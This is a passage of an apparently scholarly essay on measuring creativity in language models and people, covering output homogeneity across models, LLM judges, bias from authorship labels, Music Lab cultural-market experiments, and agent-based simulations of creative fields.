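In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per model to each request. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between vectors representing the answers, so 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise a phone case, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching". Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

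A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to unrelated prompts typically score about 0.11. Two answers to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The lowest average similarity between models, 0.71, is therefore about what different ideas on the same subject would produce. The shared subject doesn't explain all of the similarity, though, since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

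Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the ideas directly. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models, 80.5% used a river. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% did. These figures are easier to interpret than cosines, and they show very little variety. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how many would do so if asked today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

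Other studies do include people. Wenger and Kenett gave three divergent-thinking tests to 22 models and 102 people. By semantic distance, individual models' answers were at least as original as people's, but the models' answers were much more like one another, even when the comparison used only one model from each family. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with human stories from a writing forum, using both human and automatic judgements of narrative similarity. The models' stories were consistently more alike. The survey *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reports a related pattern in essays: each additional essay adds less diversity as a collection grows, and this decline is faster for models than for people.

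Anyone who claims that models are as creative as people has to specify whether they are comparing individuals or groups. One model can match one person on originality even when a hundred people using models come up with fewer ideas between them than they would have without models.

Better prompts only partly solve the problem of models giving similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés spread its answers more widely. The most effective prompts cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. D K and Hatzel found that neither telling models what to avoid nor raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, meaningfully solved the problem for stories. *IDEAFix (2026)*, which tested prompts meant to steer models away from obvious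 solutions, found that individual ideas became more novel but remained similar across models.

### The case for automated scores

Automated scores are cheap to produce, and a program that counts word sequences gives the same result every time. LLM judges are less dependable. In Lu and colleagues' tests, three runs of the same judge on the same item were consistent only 40% of the time. Even a perfectly repeatable score can depend on choices such as the range of word-sequence lengths in the Creativity Index, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

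The scores are most useful for tracking change on one task when the method stays the same. Patel and colleagues gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On alternative uses, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 everyday requests from the hivemind study, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues resampled the models 1,000 times, and both sets of prompts showed a downward trend every time.

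This is good evidence that the answers moved closer together on that measure, whether or not distance is the same thing as creativity. It is weaker evidence that ideas became less varied, because the program treated each model's whole list of uses as one text. A change in the length or layout of the lists could therefore have affected the result.

Tracking a score becomes riskier when developers try to raise it. When Wang and colleagues doubled the temperature of four models, novelty rose by 36.5%, but quality on the most unusual prompts fell by 55.3%. A developer who looked only at novelty would have recorded a large gain in creativity.

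LLM judges may be the most promising of these tools, despite their failures. Saakyan and colleagues found that LLM judges' novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences better than a measure based on word sequences. Training can also help. In *CreBench*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 79,200 expert ratings of design work by secondary-school students and AI systems. It scored 65.5% for agreement with the experts, compared with 29.3% for the best general model they tested, GPT-4V, which is now several generations old. The trained model did much better on the ideas behind the designs (84%) than on the finished drawings (40%). The ratings used to train it came from just three specialists in educational creativity, so it is at best a substitute for that panel. A poetry editor would need new ratings from different judges.

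## Whether knowledge of the maker and the setting informs or biases a judgement

An LLM judge in a benchmark usually sees a text and a rubric. A magazine editor also sees a name, a covering letter and perhaps a list of prizes. Hiding those details removes useful evidence if they are relevant to how creative the work is, but removes a source of error if they only bias the editor.

Knowing that a chatbot wrote a poem can either inform or bias a judgement of it. In an invented example, 30 in every 100 of a chatbot's poems contain a line lifted from someone else, compared with 2 in every 100 poems by people. A poem with a lifted line deserves 0.2 for originality, and any other poem deserves 0.8. An editor who can't check for copying should expect 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 from a chatbot's poem and about 0.79 from a person's, so it is reasonable to be warier of the chatbot's. If the editor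 can check and finds that a poem contains no lifted line, it deserves 0.8 whoever wrote it. An editor who still marks it down because a chatbot wrote it is either biased or relying on some other difference between chatbots and people.

Knowing who made a work is useful when it stands in for something relevant that the judge can't see. One test for bias is therefore whether this knowledge still changes the judgement once the judge can see that thing directly. The test does not apply to a field's approval under the strong form of the recognition view, which treats approval as part of the work's creativity rather than evidence of it. It still applies to details such as how long a work took or whether a machine made it.

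### What people count and models leave out

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, compared people with six language models, mostly smaller or faster versions such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They began with 26 features that, according to earlier research, people use to judge whether an idea is creative. Eight are about novelty, five are about usefulness, and another five are contextual: a well-known brand, a mass market, fashionability, social approval and credibility. The researchers asked each model to rate from 1 to 7 how important each feature was to a product's creativity, and repeated every question 100 times.

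Based on the models' average ratings, 17 of the 26 standards counted as important. "Paradigm shift" averaged 6.77 and "name brand" 1.70. Credibility, at 4.24, was the only contextual standard among the 17, and its place there is doubtful. Under the stated rule, a standard counted only if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average was above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The published intervals for credibility and five others of the 17 include 4. Applied strictly, the rule leaves 11 standards, none of them contextual.

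The method could not show that models use a wider range of standards than people, because the list contained only standards that people use. People score 26 by construction, and the study would have missed any standard that only the models use. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated standards may also differ from the ones it applies, so they went on to study actual ratings.

In the second study, 293 people wrote 1,103 usable ideas for solving two workplace problems and saving water. Three trained evaluators and the six models rated the ideas. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.50 with the evaluators'. The evaluators' averages had a reliability of 0.71, so even a perfect measure of their shared judgement would have correlated with those averages at only about 0.84. The models therefore captured a good part of that judgement, but far from all of it.

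GPT and Grok, which had each endorsed 20 standards, agreed best with the evaluators, at 0.52 and 0.49. Claude and Gemini, with 12 and 11 standards, both scored 0.41. Lyu and colleagues conclude that models with broader standards agree more closely with people. The figures fit that conclusion, but with only six models, some other difference between them could explain the order. Neglect of context also cannot explain much of the gap between models and people here, because ideas from research participants have no brand or reputation to consider.

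### One sentence about a product

The third study added context to product descriptions. Lyu and colleagues chose 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that were not yet available to consumers, and described each one's features, components and use. Some people read only this description, while others also read a sentence that matched one of the five contextual standards. Each of the 1,195 people in the final sample rated one product's creativity from 1 to 7. The models rated every version, each in a separate conversation.

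The extra sentence raised people's ratings by 0.18 points on average and the models' by 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. Fashionability had the largest effect on people, at 0.33 points, followed by brand at 0.29 and a mass market at 0.16. People and models responded about equally to social approval and credibility. This only partly matches the first study, in which the models rated social approval nearly as unimportant as the mass market.

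An average shift of 0.18 on a seven-point scale is small, though it could reorder products with similar scores. The figure may also be somewhat too high, because Lyu and colleagues excluded 305 of their 1,500 participants for failing an attention check. Participants who had read a contextual sentence had to pick it out afterwards, while the others failed only if they claimed to have seen one. The check was planned in advance, but it was harder for the first group, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed. At best, the result applies only to people who noticed the sentence.

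The models' marks could be steady simply because they vary little in general. If a model gives almost everything the same mark, as Llama 3.3 did with machine-written stories, an extra sentence will barely change its marks, whether or not it takes context into account.

These results don't show whether people were right to be influenced. Lyu and colleagues wrote all five sentences for all 15 products, so the dullest product was described as fashionable as often as the cleverest. This isolated the effect of the sentence, but it also meant that the sentence carried no information about which products were more creative. In shops, a respected brand might really make more inventive products than its rivals, and customers might have learned this from experience. An experiment that assigns brands at random can show that people use the brand, but not whether using it generally makes them more accurate.

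Nearly every experiment on source labels is limited by the same design, in which researchers assign the label "human" or "AI" without regard to quality and then measure how much the ratings change.

### Readers who think a machine wrote it

*Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, separates the effect of a story from the effect of what readers are told about its author. In the version published in 2026, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, some by people and some by ChatGPT. Sears and Weisberg told each reader that the author was a person or ChatGPT, sometimes falsely. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% better and 8% more absorbing, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also rated stories higher when they believed that a person had written them. ChatGPT's stories labelled as human-written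 received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

The finding about labels is more secure than the finding about authors, because it compares people who read the same stories. The finding about authors depends on which six stories Sears and Weisberg chose. It supports a claim about those stories, but six stories are weak evidence that ChatGPT reliably writes better fiction than people do, no matter how many people read the stories.

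Other participants read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick out the human one. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that their accuracy was about 40% in one experiment and 52% in another. The lower figure is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. If that result isn't due to chance, those readers noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps by assuming that a person must have written the better story.

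A larger project on creative writing consisted of sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Participants in the first experiments read poems and stories by ChatGPT and rated them for quality, creativity and enjoyment. Those who learned that AI had written the text rated it lower. The researchers tried repeatedly to weaken this reaction, which the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes as persistent. Believing that AI was more capable did not weaken it, as *The authenticity penalty* reports, and giving the AI a name, a gender and a backstory had inconsistent results.

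Readers also marked down a text about as much when they were told that a person and an AI had written it together as when they were told that AI had written it alone. The same pattern held for award-winning stories that people had written. This counts against the idea that readers use the label to work out who deserves credit, because readers who did so should give more credit to a text that a person helped write. A defender of that idea could answer that readers want to hear from one particular person and that any help from a machine spoils this, but that is a reason to value the text less and hardly a reason to think it less original.

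A wrong label can hurt human writers too. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes research in which readers rated stories poorly when told that AI had written them, even if a person had. The Martello Journal's contributor, if innocent, would face the same reaction.

### A label that also moves models

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, asked a narrower question, which makes bias easier to identify. In *Exercises in Style*, Raymond Queneau tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these, in Barbara Wright's English translation, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which version better matched the named style, such as "Cockney" or "Dream". One group saw no authorship labels, another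 saw correct ones, and a third saw them swapped.

| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The last two rows differ by 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models. Each figure compares one label with its opposite, so the shift from no label is smaller, about 6 to 8 points for people.

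Whether a passage sounds Cockney depends on its words, not on who wrote them. An unsure reader could still reasonably trust a famous author over a program if famous authors were usually better at this, but readers without labels slightly preferred GPT-4's versions. The correct labels therefore moved people away from what they would otherwise have chosen. When asked to explain their choices, the models treated the same features as strengths under one label and weaknesses under the other. That looks much more like bias than the use of evidence.

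However, the experiment doesn't measure creativity, because a passage can fit a style perfectly by repeating its clichés. The label that credited a human also named Queneau, so some of the effect on people may come from his fame. Haverals and Martin tried other wordings, but only on the models. In a second study, 14 models wrote in all 30 styles and judged one another's work, and the swing was still 25.8 points.

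These results seem to contradict those of Lyu and colleagues, whose models ignored context almost entirely. The two studies used different models, different kinds of context and different answer formats, and a forced choice between two similar passages can reveal a preference that a rating from 1 to 7 would hide. Lyu and colleagues suggest that LLM judges could help screen scientific proposals at an early stage because they would give less weight to a proposer's status, but Haverals and Martin's results are a reason to remove the names first.

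### What the label stands for

If a source label carries information, it should matter more for some kinds of work than for others, rather than lowering every score by the same amount. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found such a difference when they gave readers identical stories by a human author and said that either a person or an AI had written them. The AI label made readers less absorbed in stories set in the present day, but had a smaller effect on science fiction. Readers may think that writing about ordinary life requires having lived one, or they may find a machine author more fitting for a story about the future.

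Four experiments from 2023, with 2,039 participants in all, support the same conclusion. In the first, 131 business students in Hong Kong rated six Australian Aboriginal paintings. They gave the paintings an average of 3.65 out of 5 when they thought people had made them, and 3.43 when they thought AI had. This result is hard to interpret because the rating combined creativity and quality with authenticity. Who painted an Aboriginal picture affects its authenticity, so the AI label could lower the score without making anyone think the picture less original. The second and third experiments, on supermarket posters and ideas for new businesses, found practically no difference between the labels.

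The fourth experiment comes close to the test described earlier. The researchers suspected that people mark down AI's work because they assume it took little effort. They told 808 people who had made each of five paintings and how long it had taken. Paintings with a human label scored 4.27 and those with an AI label 3.84, a gap of 0.43, whereas a longer production time added only 0.10. People even preferred paintings supposedly made quickly by a person to paintings supposedly made slowly by an AI. The effect of the label therefore wasn't only due to assumed effort, at least as measured in time. People may have taken a human label to mean that the maker belonged to a tradition, which would explain why the label mattered for Aboriginal art and not for posters. However, this time the rating included whether a painting was "appropriate", and some people may think it inappropriate for a machine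 to imitate Aboriginal art at all.

The poster study also shows why explanations based on correlations need caution. People thought that the AI had worked less hard than a human designer, and those who saw more effort in the posters rated them as more creative. The researchers calculated that perceived effort produced a 0.29-point gap in creativity ratings between the AI and human labels, but the actual gap was 0.03. Either something else favoured the AI by almost the same amount, or people who liked the posters assumed that more work had gone into them.

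In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people assess a short story labelled as written by a human or an AI, then asked how much money or work they would give to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their assessments but didn't reduce the time they spent reading or what they would pay or do for the ending. Some of the penalty may therefore be a view about AI that readers express when asked for a rating. The result also suggests that a label can affect recognition without affecting uptake.

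### Watching a robot draw

A viewer who watches a work being made gets more direct evidence about its maker than a label's claim provides. *How Does Embodiment Affect the Human Perception of Computational Creativity* (2022), which set out a plan for studying this with robots, distinguishes three levels of evidence. A viewer can see the finished artefact, the artefact as it takes shape, or the machine at work on it. The first level mainly shows the product, the second adds the process, and the third adds hints about the producer.

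Niki Pennanen and colleagues at Aalto University and the University of Helsinki then ran the experiment, which Neuroscience News' *Seeing Is Believing* describes. They commissioned still-life drawings from an artist and programmed two robots, a sleek robotic arm and a more mechanical-looking plotter, to reproduce them. They told participants that AI was driving the robots. In two laboratory experiments, with 30 and 60 people, participants first judged a finished drawing, then saw a video of its lines appearing on the page, and finally saw the robot drawing it. The more they saw, the more creative they judged the robot to be. The robot's shape made no significant difference, though 90 people are too few to rule out a modest one.

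The robots had made none of the artistic decisions, so participants who gave them more credit after seeing them move were mistaken, though they had no way of knowing it. The movements were a real sign of skill and planning, but the artist's rather than the robots'. If the robots had composed the pictures, the same video might have been good evidence of how they did it.

The order of the stages is also a problem. A viewer can't forget having seen a robot, so it makes sense to show the robot last, but ratings might also have risen because people had spent longer with the drawing or guessed what the researchers expected. Showing each level to a different group would separate these explanations.

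In any case, if one laboratory shows judges only finished pictures and another also brings its robot, the second system has an advantage unrelated to its pictures. Christian Guckelsberger, the study's senior author, points out that developers could also add features that make a system seem more creative without changing how it performs.

### When context deserves weight

One reason to think that knowing the maker or setting biases a judgement is that a story has the same sentences whatever its label. A rating that changes with the label must therefore be measuring something besides the sentences. Status makes the bias worse over time, because a well-known writer gets the benefit of the doubt, wins another prize and becomes even better known.

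Knowledge of the maker and the setting can inform a judgement because some questions about creativity depend on more than the work itself. Learning that a Rembrandt is forged, or that a chatbot gives the same metaphor to many of its users, corrects a mistake about the work's originality.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of context. They also depend on what the judge is trying to find out.

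| Kind of context | What it could be evidence of | Claim it bears on | Reading that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance: date, earlier works, copying | Originality | All four | Information |
| Independence: who supplied which ideas | The maker's share of the originality | Reliable system, creative agent, equal to people | Information |
| Number of rejected attempts | How often the maker succeeds | Reliable system, equal to people | Information |
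| Intention | Meaning, and whether the result was an accident | Creative agent, and some single works | Information, if the account is true |
| Effort | Care, where a judge can't check quality | A single work, weakly | Mostly bias |
| Brand and fashionability | Appeal to buyers | A single work, weakly | Mostly bias |
| Mass market, social approval, credibility | Effectiveness | A single work | Doubtful |
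| Bare label, "human" or "AI" | Any of the first five rows | Depends on what it stands for | Doubtful |

Whether the maker came up with a remark independently affects how much credit they deserve, as with Boden's girl and *Macbeth*, but not whether the remark is good. Likewise, the number of rejected attempts affects what readers can infer about a chatbot's usual work, but not how good the chosen poem is.

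Intention matters most when judging whether a system is a creative agent, but it can also matter when judging a single work whose meaning depends on it, such as Duchamp's urinal. Both judgements require a reliable account of the intention, which a chatbot may not give.

Effort is harder to defend as a basis for judgement. An idea that came in a moment is no less original than one that took a year. Knowing that a work took a long time may help people guess whether it is careful when they can't tell from the work itself. But it should matter little to a judge who can examine the work properly, and it is a poor way to compare people with programs that finish in seconds.

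Of the five kinds of context that Lyu and colleagues tested, fashionability is the clearest candidate for bias, and it affected people's judgements most. Being fashionable may be evidence that people want a product, but if it suggests anything about originality, it suggests that the product resembles what others are already buying. The people in the study may have been using "creative" to mean something like "attractive". If so, they were not applying the standard definition of creativity, and the models' judgements, which the sentence about fashionability did not affect, were closer to that definition.

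It is less clear whether credibility and a mass market inform or bias a judgement, because a description of an unreleased gadget can't show whether it works or whether anyone will want it. Both are questions about effectiveness. A trustworthy source makes it more likely that the gadget works, and a large market may be a sign that people will want it. Lyu and colleagues accept that a company choosing among product ideas may reasonably consider such things, and that a model that ignores them would then give the company an incomplete answer.

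### Experiments that would decide the doubtful cases

The bare label is the hardest to classify because it can suggest many things about how a work was made. Researchers could separate these by giving different groups of judges the same poems with different amounts of information. One group would see only the label, another would also see the results of a search for copied lines, and a third would also learn who had supplied the ideas and how many drafts they had thrown away. If the penalty for "AI" disappeared as judges received more facts, they had been inferring those facts from the label. If judges with all the facts still marked the machine down, the remaining penalty would reflect either bias or a preference for human authors unrelated to originality or quality. The 2023 experiment took a step in this direction with production time, and most of the penalty remained.

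A different experiment would test whether context makes judges more accurate. It would have to use true information, since random labels can't be informative. Two panels could judge the same real products, with only one panel told who made them. Engineers who weren't told the brands could later test the finished products and compare them with earlier designs. If the informed panel predicted the engineers' verdicts better than the other panel did, the brand provided information about creativity. Sales figures would not work as the later verdict, because a famous name sells products whether or not they are inventive. The informed panel would probably predict sales better even if the brand were no guide to creativity.

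Asking people to rate originality and usefulness separately might be enough to show whether information about fashionability informs or biases their judgement. If a sentence about fashion raised only the usefulness ratings, people could reasonably be using it as a clue to what buyers want. If it also raised the originality ratings, they would be making an error.

The robot experiment needs a second robot that composes its own picture and changes its plan as it draws, to compare with one that replays an artist's drawing, as in the Aalto study. If watching the process raised judges' scores more for the robot that composed, they would be learning from what they saw. If it raised both robots' scores equally, they would be responding to the performance.

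## Actual and simulated recognition as measures

Fields judge works by printing, buying, exhibiting and citing them, and rarely by rating them from 1 to 5. An evaluation could therefore include the field by recording what happens to a work after its release. It could also use an artificial field made of programs that accept or reject works.

On the strong form of the recognition view, a record of acceptance supplies what originality alone lacks. On the weak form, the record is evidence, and its strength depends on how much of a work's success is due to the work itself. This is hard to determine because each work is released only once. If a novel sells a million copies, nobody can repeat its release under the same conditions to see whether it would sell as well again.

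### The same songs in eight worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment that repeated the release of the same songs to separate audiences. The Music Lab website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of them young Americans. Visitors who played a song had to rate it from one to five stars and could then download it. The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with no downloads.

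*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) compares two experiments, each with eight worlds of about 700 people. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality in downloads. It is 0 if every song gets the same share and close to 1 if one song gets them all.

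| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of songs in the eight worlds | Random | Most downloaded first |
| Chance that a visitor to a world played its top song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance that the visitor played a middling song | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Seeing other people's choices made the hits bigger and made it harder to predict which songs would be hits. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's unpredictability as the difference in its share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs. Some difference is inevitable, because each world recorded only about 20 downloads per song. The researchers therefore split the independent group at random into halves and compared those too. Songs' shares differed more between worlds than between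 the halves, so the small number of downloads cannot explain the whole effect. Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated* quotes Watts's example of a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another.

The songs themselves still mattered. Those that did best in the independent group rarely did very badly in a world, and the worst rarely did very well. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over all eight worlds, the averages from the two experiments correlated at 0.93. The average over eight worlds was therefore a good guide to which songs people liked, although a single world was a noisy one.

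Popularity can also be faked for a while. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts showed visitors the songs' popularity in reverse order. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the reversed order did not take hold across the market as a whole.

These experiments measured liking rather than creativity. Nobody asked the visitors whether a song was original, and a song may appeal to people because it sounds like others they know. Salganik and colleagues first called a song's popularity in the independent group its "quality", but Salganik and Watts later used the more accurate term "appeal". The results therefore bear on the value of a single work, which is one of the two parts of the standard definition of creativity.

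They also show why agreement within a field can mislead. People who see one another's choices agree more, so success in any one world looks deserved afterwards, but separate worlds agree less with each other. The reference works that agreed so closely about Western artists all came from the same world.

### What success elsewhere can predict

Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment, with an independent group and two worlds, on 2,930 people who were older, more often male and more international than the earlier participants. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had been in the bottom half in six of the second experiment's eight worlds, but it came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. The songs' appeal in the two independent groups correlated at only 0.37, so rerunning the experiment with one audience, however many times, would not have shown what the other audience liked.

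They then asked how well an executive could predict a song's share of downloads. The simplest guess gives each of the 48 songs an equal share. The table shows how much the error fell from that baseline when predictions used other information.

| Information used | Predicting a world in experiment 2 | Predicting a world in experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the independent group of the same experiment | 16% | 38% |
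| Shares in a world from the other experiment | 2% | −3% |

In the second row, knowing what had succeeded with a different audience was practically useless, which is a problem for anyone who treats a hit as evidence of merit that carries over between audiences. The first row probably understates how much appeal matters. Salganik and Watts used the independent shares as predictions without adjusting them, and those shares were far more equal than the shares in the worlds. Even if the independent shares had ranked every song correctly, the error would have been large because the predicted shares for the hits would have been too small. The measure of appeal was also somewhat noisy, since the second experiment's independent group had about 46 downloads per song.

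### Where artists start

A real field has only one history, but the records are better than they used to be. For *Quantifying reputation and success in art*, Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the exhibition histories of 496,354 artists between 1980 and 2016. They linked two galleries or museums whenever an artist showed at one and then at the other, and gave each institution a prestige score, which was high if the institution had strong links to others with high scores. The scores matched experts' grades and the prices of work by the artists whom the institutions showed, though the calculation used neither.

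The researchers then compared artists whose first five exhibitions were, on average, in the top 20% of institutions with artists whose first five were in the bottom 40%. Ten years after the fifth exhibition, 39% of the first group were still exhibiting, compared with 14% of the second. Among artists with longer careers, 58.6% of those who started high were still in the top 20% for their last five recorded exhibitions, and 0.2% had fallen to the bottom 40%. Only 10.2% of those who started low had reached the top 20%. Galleries quoted an average maximum price of $193,064 for work by artists who started high and $40,476 for work by those who started low.

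This could be luck with lifelong effects, or prestigious galleries could be good at spotting talent early. ArtsJournal's *Identification please* (2018) objects that the data fit both explanations and that more data of the same kind would not help tell them apart.

Fraiberger and colleagues argue against the talent explanation. They expect talent to be unrelated to an artist's country of birth, yet artists born in some countries were much more likely to start at prestigious institutions. This is good evidence that access to galleries is unequal, but weaker evidence about the quality of the work that galleries turned down, because artists from a country with good art schools and many patrons may be making better work by their first exhibition. Csikszentmihalyi's study of Chicago art students has the same ambiguity.

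Fraiberger and colleagues suggest that prestigious venues reserve some places for a lottery among underrepresented artists. They propose this for the sake of fairness, but it would also provide the missing experiment on how these venues affect careers. If lottery winners went on to better careers than losers from the same pool, talent could not explain the difference.

### If the work explains 40% of its success

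An invented example shows what all this does to a benchmark. Suppose that the work itself explains 40% of the variance in recognition, so that the other 60% comes from things like who happened to see it first. If every quantity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

success = √0.40 × appeal + √0.60 × luck

where "luck" means everything that isn't in the work. Two groups of people with the same tastes but no contact share the appeal and not the luck. A work's success in one group therefore correlates with its success in the other at √0.40 × √0.40 = 0.40. Its success in either group correlates with its underlying appeal at √0.40, or about 0.63.

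The first figure may be higher for real songs. If the two Music Lab experiments were similar enough to combine, a correlation of 0.93 between averages over eight worlds implies, by the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of about 0.6 between the rankings in two single worlds. But Salganik and colleagues suspect that influence is far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics, so the figure could well be lower there.

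A benchmark based on prizes, sales or citations has to allow for this luck. Even a perfect judge's assessments of appeal would correlate with sales at only 0.63. If half the works counted as successes, and appeal and luck both followed bell curves, that judge would classify about 72% of the works correctly. Lu and colleagues' LLM judge matched 54% of a conference's decisions on papers. If luck affected those decisions as much as it affected sales in the example, the best possible score was about 72%, still well above the LLM judge's.

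Winners also look better than they are. If the correlation between appeal and sales is 0.63, a book whose sales are two standard deviations above average would, on average, be only about 1.3 standard deviations above average in appeal (0.63 × 2). A single prize for a machine-written book is therefore modest evidence that the book is good, even before considering how many other books the machine wrote.

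Averaging over many works reduces the effect of luck if each work's luck is independent. Over 100 poems by one program, the luck in the average success would have a standard deviation of √(0.60/100), or about 0.08. But the gallery records suggest that an artist's works may share some of their luck. Suppose that a third of the luck in the example, or 20% of the total variance, comes from the maker's reputation and is shared by all 100 poems. The standard deviation is then √(0.20 + 0.40/100), or about 0.45, and would hardly shrink if the program wrote a million poems. This matters for the claim that a system reliably produces creative work, because all of a language model's poems share one reputation, however many it writes. It matters even more for the claim that a system equals people, because the people in the comparison have different reputations, which partly average out.

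Some records of uptake are less affected by social influence than others. People can see citation counts and bestseller lists while choosing, just as they can see download counts in a Music Lab world. Ten magazines that receive the same poem without knowing one another's decisions are more like ten independent listeners. Their first decisions would be better evidence than the poem's eventual fame, especially if the editors did not know who wrote it. That would more or less recreate a blind panel, with the advantage that the editors bear the consequences of their choices.

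None of these records bears on whether a system is a creative agent.

### A society of curious programs

Simulation seems to avoid the problem of having only one history, since a program can run the same history a thousand times. Rob Saunders and John Gero began building the best-known simulations of a field around 2001. Their agents are small programs, much simpler than today's chatbots, that make pictures and react to pictures by others. *Artificial Creative Systems* (Saunders, 2011) explains how the design follows Csikszentmihalyi's model of individual, domain and field.

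1. An agent makes a picture from a mathematical expression. It usually gets the expression by combining parts of earlier ones.
2. It compares the picture with those it has stored and calculates how novel the picture is.
3. It converts the novelty into a number for interest, which is highest for moderate novelty.
4. If the interest is high enough, it sends the picture to other agents.
5. Each of them calculates the picture's novelty from its own experience, and its interest from its own preferences.
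6. If an agent other than the maker finds the picture interesting enough, it can enter a shared store, which is the domain. Agents can then build new pictures from it.

Step 6 is the recognition view in miniature. A picture that interests only its maker never enters the domain.

The rule in step 3 is called the Wundt curve. The psychological idea behind it is that people are bored by what they know well and put off by what is too strange. Motz (2025), who rebuilt the model on a larger scale in *Modeling social creativity with large-scale multi-agent systems*, a thesis that Saunders supervised, writes it as

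H(x) = R(x) − α × P(x)

Here x is novelty from 0 to 1, H is interest, R is a reward for novelty and P is a punishment for too much of it. R and P are both S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1, but P starts to rise later. The number α, which Motz sets at 1.2, makes the punishment slightly stronger than the reward. Each agent has its own preferred level of novelty, which sets where its two curves rise. With Motz's settings, the formula gives these values for two agents:

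| Novelty of the picture | Interest, if the agent prefers 0.5 | Interest, if the agent prefers 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

A picture with a novelty of 0.9 slightly repels the first agent and mildly interests the second. The agents may also rate its novelty differently, because they have seen different pictures.

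*Novelty-Seeking Multi-Agent Systems* describes how cliques formed among Saunders and Gero's agents as they gave positive feedback to works that suited their own curves. Rival schools of taste can therefore form without rival theories of art. This result about evaluators shows only one way in which schools could form. Real painters also form schools because they share a teacher or a dealer.

The result may also be fragile. Motz notes that the early models usually had fewer than twenty agents and needed artificial constraints to produce cliques. With hundreds of agents, more complex social structures appeared, but cliques did not last. Motz had also replaced the method for detecting novelty, so the increase in agents may not be the only reason for the change.

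A more basic limitation is that the agents judge pictures only by their novelty. A picture has to be moderately unlike what an agent has seen, but it does not have to be beautiful, useful or true. In Motz's version, even the novelty is relative, because the program regularly rescales the scores so that recent pictures spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. If every agent began to produce nearly identical pictures, tiny differences between them would soon count as large ones. High interest among the agents is therefore no evidence that their pictures are creative by the standard definition.

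Saunders had a different complaint about the early models, that they had no language, whereas real fields develop words for what they care about. In newer versions, a "client" agent asks a "creator" agent for something like "small dark round", and the creator works from its own understanding of those words. The client is an evaluator that acts before the work exists, much like the Florentine guild that commissioned the Baptistery doors. Andrus and Fulda (2022) list models by Gómez de Silva Garza and Gero and by Greenfield and Machado that separate the roles further, so that some agents only create and others only evaluate. These models are closer to a field with professional critics, whose tastes can differ from the artists'.

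### A creator that learns from its critics

In the models so far, evaluators choose which works survive. Jennings (2008) gives them a bigger part in *Developing Creativity*, where they supply the material from which a program forms its own taste. Jennings wanted to know when a program stops being an extension of its programmer, and proposed that it needs "creative autonomy", which has three conditions:

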